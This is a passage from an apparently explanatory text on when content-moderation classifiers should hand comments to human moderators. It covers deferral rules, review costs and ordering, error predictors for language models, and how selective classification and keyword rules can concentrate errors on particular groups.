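Moderators can also set a quota, such as reviewing the 5% of comments on which the classifier is least confident. On an unfamiliar forum, a fixed threshold can suddenly produce more reviews than the moderators can handle. A quota keeps their workload steady but may let more mistakes through there. Neither method catches mistakes the classifier makes confidently. If it gives a friendly joke a score of 0.99, the system acts on the joke without a moderator seeing it first.

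### Learning to defer

A threshold also ignores whether the person would do any better. In *learning to defer*, developers train a system to compare the two. Nalisnick and colleagues give the rule that produces the most correct decisions, which is to hand a case over when

the person's chance of being right > the model's highest class probability.

The highest class probability is the probability the model assigns to the most likely label. If a comment has a toxicity score of 0.3, the most likely label is "not toxic", with a probability of 0.7. For a well-calibrated model, this probability is also its chance of being right. Four invented comments show how the rule differs from a threshold.

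| Comment | Model's highest class probability | Moderator's chance of being right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious insult | 95% | 93% | Model |
| Teasing between two regulars | 60% | 90% | Moderator |
| Slang that the moderator doesn't know | 60% | 55% | Model |
| Sarcastic compliment | 85% | 97% | Moderator |

With a confidence threshold of 80%, the model would hand over the slang, where the moderator is no help, and keep the sarcastic compliment, which the moderator judges better than the model does.

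Developers often implement the rule by giving the classifier a third output, "hand over", alongside "toxic" and "not toxic". The training data must then include people's answers as well as the correct labels, so that the system can learn which kinds of cases people get right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) points out that most of this work assumes a person's reliability never changes.

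The system has to identify the cases on which the person is better, though it doesn't have to predict the person's answer to every case. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this becomes harder as the person's expertise becomes more fine-grained. In the extreme, the system would need so much information about when the person is right that it might no longer need the person.

Another problem arises when people know something the system doesn't, which is often why they are involved. Suppose the model is right about 80% of a certain kind of teasing comment. A moderator is right 95% of the time when the writer is a regular and 55% of the time when the writer is a newcomer, and each group writes half of these comments. If the system has no information about the writers, it can only use the moderator's average of 75%, so it keeps every comment and is right 80% of the time. Handing over only the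 regulars' comments would raise accuracy to 87.5%, but the system can't learn to do this unless developers give it information about the writers. Moderators who know that it matters whether the writer is a regular could write a condition based on account age.

### When is a review worth its cost?

The rule for learning to defer treats people's time as free and all mistakes as equally bad. If reviewers are reliable, a simple cost rule takes both into account. The system should hand a case over when

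(chance of error) × (cost of an error) > cost of a review.

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to reviewing a comment, 4 to wrongly removing a harmless comment, and 10 to leaving a toxic one up. For a comment labeled toxic, review is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 1/4, which means a score below 0.75. For a comment labeled harmless, it is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 1/10, which means a score above 0.10. Moderators should therefore review comments that score between 0.10 and 0.75. A single confidence threshold can't produce this range, because scores of 0.2 and 0.8 represent equal confidence.

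If reviewers make mistakes, the cost of a review must include the expected cost of those mistakes. With moderators who are right 90% of the time, the range in the example shrinks to about 0.15 to 0.57.

In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) applied the same rule to a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be above 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon, on a given day. They counted a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as having a person review a prediction, and a false alarm as 3 times as bad. The rule therefore sent a "warm" prediction to a person if its chance of being wrong exceeded 33%, and a "safe" prediction if that chance exceeded 1%.

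They also prove that reviews increase accuracy only if the reviewers are more accurate than the model on the cases they receive. In their test, the model was right on 93% of the days handed to reviewers, because the heavy penalty for a miss led the system to hand over many predictions that were probably correct. Simulated reviewers who were 90% accurate lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were 95% accurate raised it to 93.6%. A forum therefore shouldn't assume that review always improves accuracy, though reviewers who are less accurate than the model can still be worth having if they prevent enough serious mistakes.

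### Which comments should moderators review first?

Many moderation teams review the comments with the highest toxicity scores first. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, 2021) compared this with first reviewing the comments the classifier was least certain about. They trained BERT classifiers on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 English-language news sites. About 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments and 2.5% of the news comments were toxic.

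For a score p, they measured uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. They obtained p in five ways:

- from a single BERT classifier;
- by averaging ten runs of one classifier with random parts switched off (*MC dropout*);
- by averaging ten separately trained classifiers (an *ensemble*);
- from a classifier modified to take account of how far a comment is from the training data (*SNGP*);
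- by averaging ten of these modified classifiers.

The table shows how the classifiers did without human review. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUROC, Wikipedia | AUROC, news | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Accuracy, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 0.973 | 0.780 | 92.3% | 96.3% |
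| MC dropout | 0.973 | 0.781 | 92.7% | 96.7% |
| Ensemble | 0.974 | 0.785 | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| SNGP | 0.974 | 0.770 | 92.3% | 96.4% |
| SNGP ensemble | 0.974 | 0.775 | 92.3% | 96.3% |

All five methods became much worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones on the news sites, yet their accuracy rose because toxic comments were so rare there. A program that labeled every comment harmless would have been right about 97.5% of the time, so a news site that looked only at accuracy would have been falsely reassured.

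### How much a review adds

For the human side, Kivlichan and colleagues simulated a moderator who always gives the right answer. The team is then right about a comment if the model is right, or if the model is wrong and the moderator reviews the comment. These two possibilities can't both occur, so their shares add up:

team accuracy = share the model has right + share that is both reviewed and wrong.

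The second share equals the share of comments reviewed times the share of those reviewed comments that the model had wrong. Kivlichan and colleagues call this last number *review efficiency*. This gives

team accuracy = model accuracy + (share reviewed) × (review efficiency).

Suppose a classifier is 92% accurate on 1,000 comments, so it makes 80 mistakes. Moderators review 100 of the comments and correct the 40 that the classifier got wrong. Team accuracy is then 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 96%. If the moderators had picked the 100 comments at random, they would have corrected about eight mistakes and reached 92.8%.

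The formula is easy to adjust for moderators who make mistakes. If they are right about 95% of the comments they review, team accuracy falls from 96% to 95.5%.

Reviewing uncertain comments first raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. The whole team's AUROC rose by about 0.01. Its *AUPRC*, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall, rose by about 0.05. These gains look small next to the rise in efficiency because moderators review only a small share of the comments. If they review 1%, an extra 30 points of efficiency adds 0.3 points to accuracy.

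Kivlichan and colleagues tested quotas from 0.1% to 20% of all comments. They present most of the comparison as graphs, but they also describe roughly where each strategy did better. The table covers classifiers trained in the standard way.

| Measure of team performance | Wikipedia | News sites |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Uncertain first, at every quota | Uncertain first, at every quota |
| AUPRC | Uncertain first, up to about 10% | Uncertain first, at every quota |
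| Accuracy | Uncertain first, up to about 10% | Uncertain first, up to about 5% |
| Share of the model's mistakes found | Uncertain first, up to about 15% | Uncertain first, up to about 2% |

For any single classifier, the last two rows should change at the same point, since finding more mistakes raises accuracy. The points differ here because the descriptions compare different classifiers.

Moderators who start with the highest toxicity scores find few mistakes at first because the classifier is usually right about comments that score 0.99. They find more as they work down to scores just above 0.5. The classifiers made more false alarms than misses, so a team that can review nearly everything labeled toxic will eventually find more mistakes this way. On the news sites, where toxic comments were rarer, it took fewer reviews to reach that point. But moderators using this strategy find false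 alarms long before they find any toxic comments the classifier labeled harmless.

The best order also depends on what happens to comments nobody reviews. If a forum removes comments only after a moderator approves the removal, reviewing uncertain comments first would leave obvious abuse online. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that such forums review a mix of highly toxic and highly uncertain comments.

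The choice of strategy mattered more than the choice of uncertainty method. On Wikipedia, the choice of strategy improved the team's AUROC more than any change to the classifier did. On the news sites, a training method that concentrates on difficult comments raised the single classifier's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.80 but made its uncertainty a worse predictor of its mistakes.

The simulated moderator probably makes reviewing uncertain comments look better than it is. A classifier can be uncertain because it has seen too few similar comments, which a person may be able to make up for. It can also be uncertain because people disagree about such comments, and then a real moderator may do little better than the classifier. The study also doesn't rule out that many mistakes never reach a moderator because the classifier is confident about them. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that a classifier that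 relies on certain words or dialects can be confidently wrong about reclaimed slurs, so its mistakes may affect some groups more than others.

### Predicting when a language model is wrong

Large language models offer more signals than a single toxicity score, and a developer could tell the model to hand difficult cases to a person. But *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested language models in five areas, including content moderation, and found that the level of risk at which they hand over a case varies substantially from model to model.

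Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, therefore trained a second, much simpler model to predict whether a language model's moderation decision was right. The language model answered each question with a number: 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 for "not enough evidence" and 3 for "the policy doesn't settle this". The simple model, a form of linear regression, then used three kinds of signals:

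- the probabilities that the language model assigned to the possible answers, including how far the likeliest was ahead of the second;
- the confidence that the language model stated when asked, from 0 to 100;
- whether it had chosen one of the two inconclusive answers.

Moderators can also use the inconclusive answers to decide what to do next. A video without a transcript may need an experienced reviewer, while a gap in the policy needs a new rule. The researchers also tried a fourth kind of signal, taken from the model's step-by-step reasoning. They dropped it because asking for reasoning made the model more confident without making its confidence more accurate.

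They drew separate training and test cases from each of two datasets. One contained 1,680 English texts labeled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other was multimodal, with 1,500 short videos in 12 languages and their text, thumbnails and transcripts. The table shows how well the signals separated correct decisions from mistakes, again measured by AUROC. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision gets a higher score than a randomly chosen mistake.

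| Language model | Text, best single signal | Text, all signals | Multimodal, best single signal | Multimodal, all signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| gpt-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 0.857 | 0.898 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
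| gemini-2.0-flash-001 | 0.828 | 0.863 | 0.625 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |

On text, combining the signals helped with all seven models, though the gain was tiny for gpt-4o. On the multimodal data, it helped with only three of the nine models and made little difference for five. For gemini-2.5-flash-lite, it was clearly worse than using a single signal. The predictor also had fewer multimodal cases to learn from, about 800 compared with 3,500 for text. Since Bachar and colleagues trained a new predictor for each dataset, the results don't show whether a predictor trained on one platform would work on another.

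Yu and colleagues had less success combining signals. Their error predictor for river temperatures used six kinds of signal and separated mistakes from correct predictions slightly better than confidence alone (0.889 compared with 0.869). Yet decisions based on it led to greater losses, equivalent to 0.57 reviews per day compared with 0.42. Because a missed warm day counted as such a large loss, the predictor had to distinguish risks just above 1% from risks just below it, and it had only 1,195 training cases. With 12 other classifiers, the predictor led to smaller losses than confidence alone for six and greater losses for the other six.

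### The reported savings are mostly an accounting error

Bachar and colleagues also report that their method saves a great deal of money. For gpt-4o-mini on the text data, trusting every decision cost $127, while handing over 148 cases reduced the cost to $38. Their formula is

cost = M × (missed errors) + (R − M) × (caught errors) + R × (unnecessary reviews),

where M is the cost of a mistake and R is the cost of a review, which they set at about 0.64 times M.

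The formula double-counts the benefit of catching an error. Catching an error removes it from the missed errors, which lowers the cost by M, and the second term then subtracts M again. The paper describes the result as a cost relative to always trusting the model, but missed errors should then add nothing, because always trusting the model would let the same errors through.

The published figures are enough to correct this. The test set contained 150 errors, and missing all of them cost $127, so a missed error (M) costs about $0.85 and a review (R) about $0.54. The 148 reviews cost about $80. The formula gives $38 only if the system caught about 100 errors and missed about 50. The missed errors cost about $42, which brings the total to about $123.

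| Method for gpt-4o-mini, text data | Reviews | Errors caught | Reported cost | Missed errors plus reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every decision | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Best single signal | 331 | about 103 | $132 | about $219 |
| All signals | 148 | about 100 | $38 | about $123 |

Handing cases over therefore saved about 3% compared with trusting every decision, whereas the saving based on the reported figures would be 70%. For the other six models on the text data, the same correction gives costs of about $128 to $164, so handing cases over saved nothing. On the multimodal data, it saved nothing for any of the nine models.

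If a review costs 64% as much as a mistake, it is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 64%. About 68% of the cases that gpt-4o-mini's system handed over were errors, so the reviews saved only slightly more than they cost. The researchers chose their threshold with a formula that counts the benefit of a review twice, which makes a review seem worthwhile at a 32% chance of error. Their systems therefore probably handed over too many cases. The researchers also recalculated the costs for cheaper and more expensive reviews. For gpt-4o-mini on text, these figures fall and then rise as reviews become more expensive, which can't happen if the system hands over the same cases each time.

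The error predictor itself is still useful. For gpt-4o-mini, it found about as many errors as the best single signal with fewer than half the reviews. After the correction, its total cost was lower than that of any single signal for six of the seven models on text. The savings would be much larger if a review cost a tenth as much as a mistake. The same 148 reviews would then cut the total cost by more than half. Reviews may cost this little on many forums, since a moderator can often judge a comment in seconds.

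### What happens to handovers on unfamiliar images?

A system that learns when to hand cases over might learn patterns that exist only in its training data. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) tested this on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. About 3% of the photographs showed glaucoma.

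The researchers compared two learned methods with five based on uncertainty. If a system hands over the right images, its accuracy on the images it keeps should rise as it hands over more. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of accuracy on diseased eyes and accuracy on healthy ones, because few images showed glaucoma.

The learned methods had problems even on familiar images. At first, they handed over images they would have misclassified, but accuracy on the remaining images began to fall once one method had handed over about 15% and the other about 40%. One of them had learned to hand over mostly images of diseased eyes, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Both were also hard to adjust. A hospital can change the number of handovers from an uncertainty method by moving the threshold, but with a learned method it has to retrain the model with a different cost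 setting. Small changes in that setting sometimes had large effects.

The researchers then blurred the test images or added random noise, which made the learned methods less reliable. With one method, lowering the penalty for handing over sometimes led to fewer handovers. With noisy images, the other method handed over the wrong ones at every level, so its accuracy on the rest kept falling.

Some uncertainty methods did better. The best was SWAG, which estimates uncertainty from how the model's internal settings varied during training. A *Bayesian neural network*, which treats those settings as uncertain quantities, also worked on noisy images, but its uncertainty values were so small and close together that choosing a threshold would be hard in practice. MC dropout did badly even on familiar images. The results therefore favor particular uncertainty methods, but they don't show that uncertainty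 methods in general will be safer than learned ones.

All seven methods failed on photographs from a camera that wasn't used for the training images. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 44% to 55%, while guessing would achieve 50%. The ensemble detected only 4% of the eyes with glaucoma, and one of the learned methods detected none. Wundram and Baumgartner did not test handovers on these images, because almost none of the classifications would be worth keeping at that accuracy.

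The study covers one disease and two learned methods, and it did not use doctors' answers. It trained the learned methods with a fixed penalty for handing over a case, so they could not learn which images doctors find easy, which is the main advantage of learning to defer. Still, a moderation team has the same reason for caution, because a handover system trained on one platform may pick the wrong comments to hand over on another.

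### Distrusting cases far from the training data

Another safeguard overrides the model's confidence when a case looks too unfamiliar. The one Yu and colleagues added to their river system measures how far each day's weather and river conditions are from those in the training data. If a day is farther away than 95% of the training days, the system treats the chance of error as at least 50%, however confident the model is. If the reviewer is reliable, the cost rule then hands over every such day when an error would cost more than two reviews.

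This fallback needs no labels from the new location, so it can work from the first day. The researchers tested it at ten other river stations, where the original model was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days. A rule based on the model's confidence handed over only 8% to 36% of days, so it left many mistakes in place. The fallback handed every day at every station to a person. With a perfect reviewer and no limit on reviews, this was the cheapest option at eight of the ten stations.

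The fallback correctly detected that the model was poorly suited to the data, but it couldn't identify which predictions were wrong. When the researchers limited reviews to a fixed share of days, choosing those days with the fallback's help worked about as well as using confidence alone. On a busy forum, where nobody can review every comment, moderators would need another way to choose which ones to review. A system that flags everything could at least warn them not to use the classifier until they have checked it on local comments.

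The fallback also can't detect a change in the correct answers, called *concept shift*, if the cases look the same. Concept shift occurred in the 2022 delegation experiment, where the classifier had learned to find personal attacks but the Reddit labels marked hate speech. A distance measure might have flagged Reddit's unfamiliar vocabulary, but it couldn't have detected the new definition. It can also miss changes in the cases themselves, for example if members give a familiar word a new meaning.

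### Comparison with rules written by people

None of these four studies of handovers compared its methods with delegation rules, but the methods differ in what they require and how they can fail.

| Method | Labels it needs | Who can inspect the condition | What can go wrong on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | None to run, but local labels to choose the threshold well | Anyone can read the number, but not predict which comments will pass | Confident mistakes never reach a person |
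| Learning to defer | Many correct labels, usually with people's answers | Mainly developers, by testing the system | It hands over the wrong cases |
| Error predictor | Correct labels for many past decisions | Developers, who can examine the weight of each signal | The signals no longer indicate mistakes |
| Distance-based fallback | None from the new site | Developers, who can check the distances | It flags everything, or misses a new definition |
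| Delegation rule | None to write, but a judged sample to check | Anyone who can read the rule | The classifier is unreliable on the chosen words |

People who write delegation rules still have to judge comments, so the difference in labels is smaller than it appears in the table. A team that judges 100 reports to check a rule could use a similar sample to check a confidence threshold. Trying the threshold first makes sense because it takes little effort and may be enough. In the 2022 experiment, a stricter classifier did at least as well as people's rules on Wikipedia but not on Reddit, where the words people chose contained information that the classifier's confidence did not.

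Rules are also easier for a community to discuss and change than a learned handover system, which usually needs a developer and new training data. Kivlichan and colleagues similarly suggest that a review strategy that is easy to explain to moderators may be preferable to a more complex one that does better in theory.

The main advantage of the automatic methods is that they can treat two comments with the same keyword differently. A forum could combine them with a delegation rule. For comments that contain "idiot", the system could hide those that score above 0.95 and send the less certain ones, between 0.5 and 0.95, to a moderator. It would ignore comments without any of the chosen words unless a member reported them. Moderators would still have to judge a random sample of the hidden comments, because those would include the classifier's confident mistakes.

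## Does delegation hide or amplify a model's bias?

A model is biased, as the term is used here, if its error rate differs between groups. The classifier's confident mistakes never reach a moderator, and they may affect some groups more than others. If most of them involve one group's comments, handing uncertain cases to moderators will do little for that group, even as average accuracy rises.

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the accuracy gap between groups grows on the cases the model keeps, whether overall figures hide that gap, and whether the whole system, including the people who decide the remaining cases, becomes fairer. Suppose a classifier judges 900 comments from group A and 100 from group B, and passes a fifth of each group's comments to moderators.

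| Invented example | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Classifier's mistakes | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Accuracy on all comments | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Comments handed over | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Mistakes among those | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Comments kept | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Mistakes among those | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Accuracy on comments kept | 99% | 50% | 94% |

The gap between the groups grows from 30 points to almost 49. The overall figure hides this because it rises from 87% to 94%. Comparing how often each group's comments go to a moderator would not reveal the problem either, because the rate is 20% for both.

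The third answer depends on the moderators. If they never make mistakes, the whole system is right about 98.9% of group A's comments and 60% of group B's. Group B gains nothing, because the classifier was already right about all 20 of its comments that moderators reviewed. If moderators are right 90% of the time, accuracy is 96.9% for group A and 58% for group B, so group B does slightly worse than with the classifier alone. (Moderators' accuracy may also change with the mix of cases they receive.)

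### Confident mistakes can gather in one group

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in five real datasets on which models were known to learn a misleading clue. In one, the task is to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients most need the diagnosis because they may not have been treated yet.

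For each dataset, the researchers formed groups by combining the correct label with the clue, such as "fluid, no device". They trained ordinary models without giving them the group labels, and let each model decide only the cases on which it was most confident. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy when the model decides every case.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy as the model keeps fewer cases |
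|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair color in photographs | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Rises, then falls |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs | Medical device in the X-ray | Rises, then falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Sometimes rises slightly, sometimes falls |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises more slowly than in other groups |

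Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, when the model kept only half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. The gap between them grew from 12 points to 20, and the worst group's error rate went from one and a half times the other group's to five times. On CelebA, accuracy fell in the worst group, which was usually blond men. They made up less than 1% of the training photographs, and the more confident the model was about one of them, the more likely it was to be wrong.

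Part of any change in a group's accuracy comes from deciding fewer cases. To separate this from unequal treatment, Jones and colleagues compared the real systems with a hypothetical group-blind system that keeps the same number of right and wrong predictions but picks them at random, regardless of group. The real systems did substantially worse for the worst group than the group-blind system would have. In the invented example, group-blind handovers would have raised group B's accuracy on the comments kept from 60% to about 77%, instead of lowering it to 50%. Using MC dropout instead of ordinary confidence scores to estimate uncertainty produced similar results.

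### Why a stricter threshold can make things worse

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a *margin*, which is the model's confidence if the prediction is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A confident mistake therefore has a large negative margin. With a threshold t, the model hands over every case with a margin between −t and t, and its accuracy on the rest is

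(share with margin t or more) / (share with margin t or more + share with margin −t or less).

Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a group with an average margin of 1, a threshold of 1 raises the model's accuracy from 84% to 96%. In a group with an average margin of −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%. The threshold removes cases with margins between −1 and 1, which leaves the second group with far more confident mistakes than confident correct predictions.

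The researchers prove that this holds for a wide class of symmetric curves, including bell curves. A stricter threshold improves accuracy if the model starts out right at least half the time, and lowers it otherwise. They also prove that if two groups start above 50% and have curves of the same shape, again within a wide class, but one curve lies lower, then the lower group never does better than it would under group-blind handovers. The chest X-rays came close to this pattern.

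As a remedy, they tested reducing the accuracy gap between groups before setting any threshold. They used a training method called *group DRO*, in which developers repeatedly adjust the model to do better on whichever group it currently handles worst. Models trained this way had more similar accuracy across groups, and the worst group's accuracy rose consistently as the models kept fewer cases. The improvement was close to what group-blind handovers would produce, though slightly smaller on the birds and the X-rays.

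Group DRO requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to, although the finished model doesn't need this information. Moderators who adopt someone else's classifier can't retrain it this way without group labels, but they can ask the developer for accuracy figures by group. The study also covers only the cases the models kept and doesn't measure whether people would decide the others fairly, so it answers the first two questions but not the third.

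### Training handovers to be fair

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) reached a more hopeful answer to the third question in *Predict Responsibly*. They introduced learning to defer and wanted it to account for a person's biases as well as their accuracy. For example, if a doctor is biased against some patients, a less biased model should hand over fewer of those patients' cases.

During training, their system tries to minimize

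(errors of the whole system) + (fairness weight) × (unfairness of the whole system),

where unfairness is the average of two gaps between groups, one in the rate of false alarms and one in the rate of misses. If false alarm rates are 10% and 20% and miss rates are 30% and 24%, for example, unfairness is (10 + 6)/2 = 8 points. A larger weight makes the system accept more errors in exchange for a smaller gap.

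The researchers tested this on COMPAS, the data on defendants described earlier, and on health insurance records. On COMPAS, they measured fairness between Black defendants and others, and on the health records, between patients over and under 70. They had no real decisions by judges or doctors, so they trained a second model to play the human decision-maker, in three versions:

- An accurate one had extra information but ignored fairness.
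- A highly biased one learned to treat the groups unequally.
- An inconsistent one had 30% of its decisions reversed for younger defendants or for male patients.

For comparison, Madras and colleagues trained handover systems that ignored the decision-maker and applied the same penalty to every handover. The systems that accounted for the decision-maker balanced accuracy and fairness better, with both the accurate decision-maker and the highly biased one. In the biased case, they did so partly by handing over the two groups' cases at different rates to counteract the bias.

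With the inconsistent decision-maker, the best systems were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone. They passed on more cases involving people the decision-maker judged reliably and fewer involving others. The researchers divided people into four groups, by race and age on COMPAS and by age and gender on the health records. The systems with the highest overall accuracy also had the highest accuracy in their worst group, so they had not improved overall by becoming less accurate for that group.

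These results depend on the generous assumptions that developers know everyone's group, have records of the person's past decisions, and can expect that person to keep deciding in the same way. The simulated judges also knew whether a defendant would go on to commit a violent offense, which no real judge could know and which was part of what the model was predicting. Even with this advantage, they were wrong 24% of the time, compared with 29% for an ordinary model. A real moderator may know more than a classifier about a community's jokes, but doesn't know the right answers in advance.

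The two studies are compatible because they tested different systems. Jones and colleagues based handovers on the model's confidence alone, and their models had no information about groups or about the people who would take over. Madras and colleagues gave the system that information and trained it to be fair. In the invented example, such a system could learn to send more of group B's comments to moderators who judge them well. It is doubtful that it would still do so on a new platform, since learned handover systems became unreliable when Wundram and Baumgartner only blurred the images or added noise.

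### When uncertainty itself disadvantages a group

A group can also be worse off because the model is uncertain about it too often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem under British discrimination law through two hypothetical uses, predicting whether loan applicants will default and whether offenders will commit another crime. In both, a person makes every final decision and normally sees the model's prediction first.

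With *selective abstention*, the system withholds an uncertain prediction and the person decides alone. With *selective friction*, the system shows the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain. Lenders often have less data on groups that they turned away in the past, so the model may be uncertain about more applicants from those groups. Under selective abstention, more of them would then wait longer for a decision and depend on an individual loan officer's judgment.

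A rule that withholds uncertain predictions applies to everyone and doesn't mention race or sex, so the researchers think it is unlikely to count as direct discrimination. It could still be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, which covers neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A lender could defend the rule as a proportionate way to reduce mistakes, but would have to explain why it didn't use a less harmful alternative, such as correcting the model's confidence for the affected group, setting different thresholds for different groups, or showing a warning.

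Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a warning is easier to defend legally, because everyone goes through the same process and the person deciding has more information. They don't claim it leads to better decisions. They worry most about cases where the model leans toward approving a loan, a warning appears, and the lender refuses. According to earlier research they cite, most human overrides are either no better than chance or favor groups that are already better off. Their analysis contains no new measurements, so it identifies a legal risk but doesn't show how often the harm occurs.

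The law they describe can also put public bodies at legal risk if they don't check their software for bias. The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken their equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The finding did not require proof that the software was biased. This duty doesn't apply to private companies, and the researchers did not examine content moderation.

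Their concern is almost the reverse of the one in the invented example, where the classifier was too confident about group B. A moderation team that compares only how often each group's comments go to review can therefore draw the wrong conclusion. A high rate may mean extra delays, and a low rate may mean that confident mistakes escape review. The team also needs to know the accuracy for each group, both on the comments the classifier handles itself and in the final decisions.

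### What audits of toxicity classifiers found

Delegation rules for toxic comments consist of words, so the most relevant biases are those triggered by certain words or ways of writing. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues used about five million queries in 2024 to test five commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, also helped publish the Wikipedia comments used in the delegation experiment.

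All five services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged texts that reclaimed slurs or argued against hate, and missed hostile statements without obvious keywords. The worst result was on 400 texts about Jewish people from a partly machine-written dataset. Half were hateful, but Google's service labeled 385 of the 400 toxic, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

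The share of toxic texts flagged (h) and the share of harmless texts flagged (f) were almost equal. Their ratio must have been between about 0.9 and 1.1. A delegation rule covering exactly these texts would have reported nearly everything a report-all rule would, so the classifier would have added almost nothing.

The services may have changed since 2024, but Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found similar problems in newer models. They tested a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three *guard models* (language models trained to detect unsafe text). The harmless test comments resembled hate speech on the surface. They included neutral mentions of groups, replies that quoted hate in order to reject it, ordinary swearing and reclaimed slurs. The hateful comments contained no slurs or swearwords. The table shows the results for English.

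| System | Harmless comments flagged (f) | Hateful comments missed | Ratio of h to f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.7 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 1.6 |

The test comments were deliberately difficult, so error rates on an ordinary forum should be much lower. The guard models were also designed to judge requests to chatbots, not forum posts. All three researchers are linked to a company that develops a different kind of detection system, so they have an interest in the result. But they used public test comments and openly available models, so others can check their figures.

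The larger Qwen3Guard model was much better than the small one in English but not in every language, so the gap between languages again grew as the average improved. Across nine of the 11 languages tested, the larger model's average AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the small model. In Arabic, AUROC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing.

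Counting only false alarms can make the worst-served group look like the best-served one. The keyword list's Hindi words were in a different script from the comments, so it flagged no harmless Hindi comments but also missed all the hateful ones.

Dialect can have an effect similar to that of group names. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran a widely used BERT toxicity classifier on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the first set and 0.15 for the second. The classifier flagged more of the African American English tweets at every threshold between the extremes, so moderators could not have removed the difference by choosing another one.

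This is weaker evidence of false alarms than it seems, because another model assigned the dialects, nobody checked which tweets were toxic, and the two sets may have differed in subject or amount of swearing. A single pair of test sentences is easier to interpret. The classifier gave a score of 0.68 to a sentence about a "Christian guy" pointing a gun at a woman, and 0.90 to the same sentence about a "Muslim guy". A forum with a removal threshold of 0.7 would remove only the second.

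### How keyword rules could concentrate mistakes

Lai and colleagues suggest that conditional delegation could reduce a model's bias, because people can use their own knowledge and sense of fairness to decide where to trust the model. They also warn that delegation could introduce human bias if people's sense of fairness is poor, but they measured neither effect.

A delegation rule only removes reports that the classifier would make on its own, so it can't increase the number of false reports against any group. But it can remove far more of them for some groups than for others. On a hypothetical forum, gay members write 500 harmless comments, some of which contain a slur they have reclaimed, and other members write 9,500. The moderators delegate only comments that contain slurs.

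| Invented example | Classifier alone | With slur rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 400 | 180 |
| False reports against gay members | 20 (4.0%) | 18 (3.6%) |
| False reports against others | 80 (0.8%) | 2 (0.02%) |
| Precision | 80% | 90% |

The percentages in the two middle rows are shares of each group's harmless comments. Precision rises by ten points, so moderators who looked only at precision would think delegation had succeeded. The total number of false reports also falls by 80, but gay members' share of them rises from a fifth to nine tenths. Gay members still receive almost as many false reports as before, while everyone else receives almost none.

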